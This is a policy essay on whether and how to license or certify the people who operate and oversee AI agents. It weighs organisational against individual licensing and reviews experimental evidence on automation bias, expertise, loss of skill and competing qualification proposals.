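It follows that the regulator should license the bank and not each of its overseers.

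The number of overseers can matter more than their skill. Suppose a bank's AI agents request approval for 400 changes a day, and a proper check takes five minutes. One overseer can check 96 changes in an eight-hour day and has to approve the rest unchecked. Suppose a good overseer notices 90 percent of the faults in the changes they check, and a poor one notices half. Replacing a poor overseer with a good one then raises the share of all faults caught from 12 to about 22 percent, while hiring three more poor overseers raises it to 48 percent.

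Overseers with enough time may still lack the power or the motive to act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have self-control, and want to reduce the risk. A course can supply some of the knowledge. But the employer and the system's designers decide what the overseer can change, and a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when an employer measures throughput, overriding the system should not harm the overseer's career. The reactor operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom had valid licences, and their managers tolerated the sleeping.

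The most detailed proposals for regulating organisations concern AI developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, because models change too fast to be a good target. A 2024 California bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, almost certainly fell below that line and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company is more stable, and it can create risks that don't come from any one model, for instance by hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. The paper's sample wording covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

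A company might split itself up to stay below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion by so few firms would be obvious. They concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

They leave open what the law should require of a developer's staff. They mention some possibilities without endorsing them, including a chief risk officer who reports to the board and, at the strictest end, formal operator training like that in nuclear power.

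*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model can't sue the developer for damages. The protection doesn't cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses the protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

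Ball sets no qualifications for developers' staff either, but does suggest that certifiers' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and that the law might limit the proportion who come from the industry. These rules concern independence rather than competence, and a low limit would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. The commission would also have to judge whether each certifier was technically capable, so Ball's scheme still needs recognised experts, though fewer.

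Both proposals leave out deployers such as the bank, and neither gives evidence that individual competence is unimportant, which is the main objection to licensing only the organisation. Once the bank has hired enough people, their skill matters a great deal. Four good overseers would catch 86 percent of the faults, while four poor ones would catch 48 percent. A personal licence can also help an overseer refuse an unsafe instruction, because they could lose the licence by obeying it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just adding a human to it. But one of their examples of success is nuclear power, where the NRC licenses individual operators as well as plants.

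Supporters can reply that a regulator could measure the organisation's results directly, for example by planting 100 faults in the bank's ordinary queue over three months and requiring it to catch 85. The bank could meet that target by training its people, hiring more of them or buying better monitoring software. This would be much better than inspecting certificates, but the result depends on the staff the bank had in those months. If its best overseer leaves for a hospital, the bank's score may no longer be accurate, and the hospital can't learn much from it about the person it hired. Measuring the organisation's results also makes little difference for a freelancer who runs a dozen agents alone, since testing that organisation means testing that person.

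### The American release reviews

In 2026 the US government began to control frontier AI through models and companies, while denying that it was licensing anything. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the events. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish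 it.

The think tank calls this de facto licensing because a developer that has just seen what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to treat a government request as voluntary. It worries that, without published rules, a president could secretly favour allies or punish enemies. The British aero club's committee could also refuse a certificate without giving reasons, but much less money and power depended on its decisions.

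None of the steps in this account tested the skill of the people who would operate the models, and the same is true of OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes for restricted cyber abilities.

### Early licences and the people who hold them

Anyone who already has permission to work in a market gains when the state keeps others out. Economists have long made this complaint about licences for individuals, and it suggests an argument for waiting:

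1. Nobody yet knows which qualifications make an AI overseer safer.
2. A licence introduced now would therefore exclude some good overseers and admit some poor ones.
3. The people who held it would benefit from the exclusion and resist a better standard later.
4. So the state should not license overseers yet.

Milton Friedman made the classic case against occupational licences in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that members of an occupation usually seek licensing themselves, then control it and use it to limit competition. He also argued that a voluntary certificate could give customers the same information without banning anyone from practising.

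Later research supports the claim about prices. Econlib, an online economics library, reports that licensing raises the price of services by 3 to 13 percent. Makridis's *License to Work* describes a study of all 50 states in which a 10 percent rise in regulatory restrictions increased hourly wages by 3.3 percent and contributed to a 4.4 percent fall in employment.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. Kleiner's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017) finds little evidence that licensing has improved services in many fields. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists studies that found no effect on dental health, pupils' test scores, or deaths and malpractice suits involving nurse practitioners. It also lists one that found a benefit among real estate brokers. *Raising Barriers, Not Quality* (Sweetland and Carpenter, 2022), a study for the same institute, found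 no improvement in service quality. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its selection of studies calls for some caution, but Kleiner reaches a similar conclusion.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) weigh the costs and benefits of licensing in occupations that some states license and others don't. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset 80 percent of the rise in prices. So if a licence raised the price of a job from $100 to $110, customers would value the job about $8 more and be about $2 worse off. Workers lost more, because higher wages covered only 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced what workers and customers jointly gained from the occupation by 12 percent.

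These results are a warning to AI regulators, but they may not apply directly. A customer's willingness to pay doesn't reflect benefits to other people. If a bank's overseer stops an agent from attacking a supplier's server, the supplier benefits but isn't the overseer's customer. The comparison between states is also weak evidence about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, where the case for a licence is presumably stronger.

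Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) makes a similar complaint about licences for AI developers. Its author, Tom Wheeler, used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio licences. In Wheeler's experience, broadcast licences began as a way to serve the public and came to protect the businesses that held them. Wheeler also thinks that licensing the largest developers would not cover everyone who uses freely available models. The commission had the same trouble with pirate radio stations. Wheeler would prefer a new regulator that sets standards for the effects of all AI, much as the commission limits radio emissions from any device.

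Wheeler's argument is about companies, so anyone who uses it against licences for overseers should also hesitate to license the bank. Smith (2024) thinks licences for developers may work, but concedes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that overly broad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

In AI oversight, the incumbents would be whoever qualified first. If a regulator made Anthropic's certificate compulsory now, the consulting firms that had paid to certify thousands of people would have good reason to oppose any later test those people might fail.

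The usual reply is that a provisional licensing requirement can expire. The FAA's special rule for powered-lift pilots ends in 2035, and *Occupational Licensing*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, recommends sunset laws for licensing rules, like those in Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio. A licensing requirement for AI overseers could lapse after two years unless the regulator showed that it worked.

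This is a good reply only if the regulator collects the evidence in time. Licence holders would lobby for renewal, and there would be no unlicensed overseers to compare them with. The regulator could create a comparison group by exempting some applicants at random, at least for work where mistakes are reversible. Suppose licensed overseers catch 80 percent of planted faults and exempt ones catch 70 percent. With about 300 people in each group and one fault per person, the regulator would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it can't run such a comparison, it would do better to start with a voluntary certificate.

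### Qualified people in impossible jobs

Waiting for better evidence won't help if nobody can do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that most evidence is against them. Green's argument extends naturally from rules that require an overseer to rules that require a certified one:

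1. People cannot reliably correct the algorithms they oversee.
2. Officials and the public accept a flawed system more readily when a human oversees it.
3. If the system causes harm, those who chose it can blame the human.
4. A certificate would therefore add reassurance and blame without adding safety.

Of the 41 policies, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person approve every decision. Another 14 emphasise human discretion. The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but Green found no precise definition of the term in any of them.

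Green gives an example of misplaced blame from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Certifying every detective would not have made it sensible to use software with that error rate, even though a more careful detective might well have prevented this arrest.

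Green doubts that training can solve the problem. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. This problem could be worse with frontier AI. If a model writes code that its overseer can't follow, a certificate shows at most that the overseer can follow simpler code.

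Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

Critics answer that Green's first premise is too pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and point to operators who did catch automated errors. They also describe a promising design in which the machine produces a set of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. Green also cites a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and calls the limits of better oversight an open empirical question.

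Other scholars accept that overseers are unreliable but draw different conclusions. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, with collective decisions, accountability and transparency. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) criticises the impulse to require a human in the loop where automation already performs well. If Lobel is right about a particular system, it should not have an overseer to certify.

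A better answer from supporters of certification is that a practical test can show that a job is impossible. If the 50 best candidates catch only 30 percent of the faults planted in a new agent's work, the regulator has learned that nobody should rely on human oversight of that agent. Green's own proposal requires this kind of evidence, which has to come from testing people. But if the regulator lowered the pass mark to 25 percent because there were too few overseers, every certificate would give the false assurance that Green describes.

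### What would rule out individual certification

Supporters of licensing the organisation would have to show that overseers hardly differ under the same working conditions to rule out individual certification entirely. Researchers could test this by giving 100 overseers the same queue, time and authority in two separate weeks, with enough planted faults to keep luck from hiding real differences. If first-week scores did not predict second-week scores, there would be no stable skill to certify. If they did, licensing the organisation might still do more good, but individual tests would not be useless.

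Economists who oppose licences would also have to make a case against certificates, and showing that licensing raises prices isn't enough to do that. They would need to show that even an expiring licence costs more than the accidents it prevents, and that a voluntary certificate does more harm than good, perhaps because it misleads employers or because insurers make it compulsory in practice.

Green's argument would have to hold for every kind of oversight. Researchers would have to find that no realistic improvement in training, time or software would let people catch enough faults to matter, whether the agents draft letters or move money. This seems unlikely for slow, reversible work but quite plausible for agents that act faster than anyone can read. Even then, certifying operators might be worthwhile, because a person can be good at choosing an agent's task and limiting its permissions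 even if nobody can watch everything it does.

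## Whether training and testing make people better at overseeing AI

The disagreements about who should certify AI operators and overseers depend largely on four factual questions:

- Does passing a course or a test predict how someone will handle a rare failure? Anyone who wants an examination needs it to, whether the examiners are pioneers, officials or AI developers.
- Does expertise in a subject carry over to overseeing an AI that works in it? If so, a regulator can borrow overseers and examiners from older fields.
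- Does competence last when the model changes? If not, a licence that is valid for years means little.
- Does a competent person make a difference at all? If not, the state should regulate the organisation or the AI system instead.

Recent experiments give partial answers. Most are small, and the subjects are usually doctors or programmers.

### Courses, tests and rare failures

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's unaltered advice. The other half received advice with deliberate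 errors in three of the six cases.

The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. These averages include three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group was right about 62 percent of the time when the advice was wrong. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

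Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or much worse. The trial does show that people can finish a sensible course on AI and still follow bad advice quite often, so a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of safe oversight.

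A newer study has an untrained group, but its subjects were French schoolchildren. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave some classes a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the model needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 percent of these poor prompts, while the others accepted 67 percent. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others.

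These are decent improvements for two hours of teaching. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days. Half the prompts contained a fault, so the results may not apply where faults are rare. The pupils also filled in questionnaires about AI and their own thinking, but their answers did not reliably predict what they did. A regulator should therefore be wary of a written test that asks overseers how critically they treat AI.

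Courses about AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they believed it came from a human expert or an AI. People who defer too readily to any confident adviser may benefit more from practice in disagreeing than from a lecture on language models.

A practical test comes closer to the job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew the programming language Python direct a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. Although the researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 79 percent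 of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Each person met one hidden defect in each of two rounds, so the study also gives a small check on whether one result predicts the next. The published counts imply these results for the 35 people with two usable outcomes:

| Result on the first hidden defect | People | Fixed the second hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
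| Fixed it | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Missed it | 25 | 12 (48%) |

A regulator that had certified only the first ten would have chosen people who did barely better than the rest. The sample is much too small to show that there is no stable skill, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, since participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another. But the counts allow a rough estimate of how long a useful test would have to be. The correlation between the two results is about 0.11. If the true correlation is similar, the Spearman-Brown formula, which testing specialists use to predict the effect of lengthening a test, gives

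(33 × 0.11) / (1 + 32 × 0.11) ≈ 0.8

for a test with 33 hidden defects. This means that scores on two such tests would have a correlation of about 0.8, which is respectable. At about eight minutes per defect, the test would take more than four hours, before adding any tasks with correct code. If the true correlation is zero, no length would be enough.

Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. This is somewhat encouraging for trainers, but every participant received the feedback, so practice alone may explain the rise.

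Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference could be a fluke, because those 11 results came from only six people and a visible failure made no difference to later performance on average. If it is real, people's vigilance wears off within minutes, and a test with a fault in every other task will overstate how well overseers perform at work, where they may meet one fault a month.

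On balance, this evidence favours supervised practice with planted faults. It gives some support to a practical test, provided the test is long and most of the work in it is sound, but much less to a certificate for finishing a course. A regulator could learn a lot by recruiting 400 working overseers and training a random half of them. All 400 would take the practical test, with no pass mark. Their employers would then plant one harmless fault every two weeks for six months. The difference between the two halves would show the effect of the training, and comparing test scores with later catches would show whether the test was worth having.

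### Subject experts as overseers

The clearest evidence on subject expertise comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
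|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although even the best group still erred more than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an examiner who tested radiologists only with an AI that gave correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made no difference. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since real systems make far fewer mistakes and the readings had no consequences for patients.

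Other studies have found similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found much less automation bias among the more advanced trainees, though it used written cases instead of images.

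Among the 36 people in Dissanayake's study, beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it offers some evidence for choosing overseers by whether they could do the agent's work themselves rather than by how many hours they have spent with agents.

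Subject experts can also miss an AI system's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the errors the researchers had planted, including 55 percent of the largest but only 29 percent of the smallest. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong. A test for overseers should therefore record both whether candidates notice an error and what they do about it.

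Experts may also start by redoing all of the AI's work instead of choosing what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This is thorough, but it saves no labour and becomes impossible with 10,000 tests. The experts later suggested concentrating on cases where the AI was likely to be wrong or where a mistake would matter most, such as a student who had failed by a few points. An experienced teacher doesn't necessarily know how to choose these cases, but a short course could plausibly teach it.

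Experienced people can misjudge how well they work with AI, just as experienced pilots wrongly believed they could fly in cloud. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes its 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 of their own tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

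The slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for people from the original trial and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks for that reason. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers by early 2026, but warns that programmers' own estimates of the speedup can be quite unreliable. Both trials measured speed, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight, but the confident participants who missed hidden defects misjudged quality in a similar way.

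Participants in Dissanayake's study were more likely to have caught the defect when they felt they had checked a task more thoroughly than usual. Comparing one person's rating with another's was no use. A bank could ask its overseers to rate how carefully they checked each change, and send any change whose rating was unusually low for that overseer to a second person.

The evidence so far moderately favours recruiting overseers from the field in which the AI works. There is much less evidence about people from fields that merely resemble oversight, such as air traffic control, and habits from another field can mislead, as the Navy's rule against "going solid" may have done at Three Mile Island. Researchers could test whether oversight skills transfer by asking loan officers, air traffic controllers, software engineers and heavy users of AI agents to check the same mix of loan decisions and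 code, with faults planted in both. If the controllers did well on both, vigilance would be a transferable skill. If each group did well only on its own subject, a general licence for AI overseers would make little sense.

### Writing an answer key when experts disagree

Examiners know the answers to questions about faults they planted, but they don't have known answers to other questions, especially those evaluators face, such as which of two dangers to investigate first or whether an experiment would reveal anything useful. An exam on these questions needs an answer key, and the obvious way to write one is to ask experts.

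*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how difficult this is. To test whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton first had to collect human judgements. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each of 135 AI-written proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

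Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside the pair 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49 percent. It rose to 68 percent only when the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final set of 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only if the researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate human accuracy on these pairs at 77 percent. The best AI model reached 60 percent, so a regulator can't simply have a model write the answer key.

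The 77 percent is a measure of how often experts agree with each other, because nobody knows which proposals were really better. To see what it implies, assume that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77

This gives *a* ≈ 0.87, so about 13 percent of the answers in the key would be wrong. The true share could be higher, because researchers who trained in the same programmes may make the same mistakes. Some pairs may have no right answer, in which case the key records one person's preference.

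An examiner who ignored this would fail many good candidates. Suppose the exam has 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. A candidate as good as these researchers, who matches the answer key 77 percent of the time, has about a 50 percent chance of passing. Lowering the pass mark would let more experts pass, but also more people who guess.

In 17 percent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. An examiner can fix most of these problems with better drafting. But 23 percent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. The profession has not settled these questions, so an examination that covers them partly tests whether candidates share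 the examiners' opinions.

Ten researchers are a small sample, and they sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialities. Experts might agree more about narrower questions. Still, these results support testing evaluators on tasks with known answers. For instance, a developer could train a model to conceal a harmless ability and ask candidates to find it. For questions of research judgement, someone could carry out a random sample of the proposals and base the answer key on which ones produced useful results instead of on who was confident, though this would take months.

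### Competence after the model changes

An overseer who was competent last year may no longer be, because their skill has declined or the model now behaves differently.

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). If the whole difference was due to lost skill, the doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examined.

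The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show that any loss was permanent. In a separate randomised trial, similar software raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, so a hospital would have good reason to keep using it. The danger is in assuming that doctors can work as well as before when the software is off. If a bank expects its overseers to take over the agents' work in an emergency, it should have them do some of that work by hand every month and check the results.

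A change in the model can make an overseer's knowledge of it wrong, even if the overseer is as skilled as before. Suppose a bank's old model makes mistakes in 10 percent of its coding tasks, whether they concern payments or customer records. Its replacement still makes mistakes in 10 percent of the payments tasks, but in 16 percent of the customer records tasks. Someone who had spent months overseeing the old model would have no reason to check customer records tasks more closely than payments tasks, and might trust the new model on them more than a newcomer would.

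An individual overseer who reviews one task at a time also could not easily measure the gap from ordinary work, although a developer could. A researcher needs about 490 tasks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 percent, even if the tasks are independent.

The colonoscopy results and the chance that a new model will behave differently both count somewhat against a licence that lasts for years without retesting. The possible change in behaviour is also a reason to involve developers in requalification, since they can run large comparisons before a customer's overseers see the new model. But the colonoscopy study doesn't show how much an overseer's skill falls when one model replaces another. To measure this, researchers could train overseers on one model, then secretly give a random half of them work from its successor. Each group's work would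 contain planted faults typical of the model that produced it. After counting how many faults the overseers caught, the researchers would give everyone a half-day briefing on the new model and test them again. If the briefing restored the lost performance, a short lesson and retest with each major release would be enough. If performance hadn't fallen, annual retesting would probably be enough.

### Whether a competent person makes a difference

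*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. A person can achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways: by taking over when the AI fails, by catching its errors, or by working with it so well that the two together do better than either would alone.

The evidence on the most demanding of these is discouraging. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped doctors, but the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone. Medical Economics reports a similar conclusion from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. Models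 have improved a great deal since GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor to add anything on average.

But an overseer's main job is to catch errors, which can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 percent of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed correct advice 67.8 percent of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8 percent of the time. They chose correctly in 61.8 percent of trials, compared with the 75 percent they would have achieved by always following the advice.

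In every 100 trials, these participants caught about 11 errors and rejected about 24 correct answers. Their oversight was worth having only if an uncaught error did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a needless override. If the AI made only one error in 1,000 decisions, and people rejected wrong and correct answers at the same rates as before, that figure would rise to about 730. Oversight may then be acceptable for a payment that the bank can't recall, but absurd for a draft letter. Green may well be right that people can't reliably correct algorithms, but an unreliable overseer can still be worth having when the possible harm is large enough.

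Better displays have not solved the problem. The most detailed display in the same experiment raised the share of right choices to 66.9 percent, but only because participants accepted more advice, both right and wrong. They overrode 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

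People do much better when they are shown where to look. Participants in Dissanayake's study readily recognised faulty code when it failed the automatic checks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. The trial had no AI-only group, so although it shows that AI helped radiologists, it can't show whether they improved on the AI. Sánchez suggests that such tasks go well because a doctor can quickly inspect the area the software marks, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

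Gaube and colleagues expand on Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight by detailing how an overseer comes to know that something is wrong. Signs of trouble must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Training can improve how well people notice and interpret signs, but it can't supply signs that the system doesn't give. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so even excellent overseers may have fewer signs to work from.

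The framework is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. Gaube and colleagues applied it to four cases, including hiring and automated insulin delivery, and found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. The framework still makes a useful distinction between people who approve or stop single outputs and people who study a system's behaviour over many tasks and have it changed. The second group might find, for example, that a new model makes more mistakes than its predecessor on one kind of task. A skilled person may well prevent more harm by analysing 10,000 decisions than by approving the next one, and would need a different test for that work.

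The evidence so far most strongly supports regulating the organisation and the design of its systems first, because even capable people miss too much when nothing alerts them. It doesn't rule out certifying individuals, since advanced programmers fixed about three times as many hidden defects as beginners. A bank could help settle whether certification is worthwhile by randomly dividing its agents' reversible work into three streams, one with no overseer, one with overseers who scored average on a practical test, and one with the highest scorers. All the overseers would have the same time and authority. The bank would count the faults that got through in each stream, including planted ones, and the correct work that overseers stopped needlessly. If the highest scorers did no better than having no overseer, licensing them would be pointless. If they clearly beat the average scorers without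 stopping too much correct work, the bank would have good evidence that the test identified people worth certifying.

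## Proposals for AI operator qualifications compared

None of the main proposals for qualifying people who work with AI depends on a trial like the bank's. They come mostly from lawyers, professional bodies and legislators, who argue from the example of older professions. One would license everyone who uses advanced AI systems, another would license the engineers who build them, and several would approve the organisations that check them. Very few are about overseeing AI agents.

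### A driver's licence for users

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal that appeared online when GPT-4o was among the leading models, would require anyone who uses an AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk to hold a licence. Applicants would show identification, take an online course on ethics and safe use, and pass an online test. The process would take an estimated five to twelve hours. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit the issuers. Deployers would have to turn away anyone without a licence.

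The licence would be permanent unless new models required more training. It would have only one class, because a category like "trucks" would soon go out of date. The proposal doesn't specify how often a person could retake the test, or what a user would have to do to lose the licence.

Requiring a licence based on whether a system is high-risk produces odd results. A recruiter who uses AI to sort job applications would need one, but a bank engineer whose AI agents rewrite the payments software probably would not. Because there is only one class of licence, the recruiter could also move to a police facial recognition system without further training.

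The proposal is modelled on an existing online course, which takes about five hours and which many organisations require before researchers can use data about people. Such a course can teach rules, but an overseer mostly has to notice things. The doctors in Pakistan still followed faulty advice after 20 hours of training.

Like AI developers that certify their own users, the issuers would have a reason to make the test easy. The proposal itself predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences would be the most successful. Governments could prevent this by having one body set and mark the test, so that issuers competed only to prepare people for it.

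One reader objected that every licence rests on the threat of force, which is true, but also true of driving licences. The same reader disliked giving China and Russia a vote on software through an international body, though each government would still decide whether to make the standard law. The reader's best objection was that a committee would write arbitrary rules that kept out competitors and had little to do with expertise. Research on occupational licensing gives that fear some support, but a twelve-hour course is a low barrier, so this licence would more likely exclude almost nobody and teach very little.

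The *Autonomous License Compact* deals more directly with AI agents. It argues that people who run agents may be legally responsible for whatever the agents do, often without realising it, and should have both a licence and insurance. Insurance is a useful addition because an insurer loses money if it can't tell careful operators from careless ones. Insurers would learn to do this fairly quickly for common mistakes, such as agents overspending, but much more slowly for rare disasters.

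### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma blames harmful AI mainly on bad engineering. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict their outcomes. Sharma cites a review of 62 such models that found none fit for clinical use. Sharma would therefore require a licence to build commercial AI products, but not to do academic research or contribute to open-source projects.

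Engineers would need a suitable degree, and a federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide most of the other requirements. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, lets the board choose whether to hold an examination, require work experience or make licences expire.

The proposal is more specific about discipline. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate and could order more training, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. The licence would also help engineers refuse unsafe instructions, as a personal licence would for overseers.

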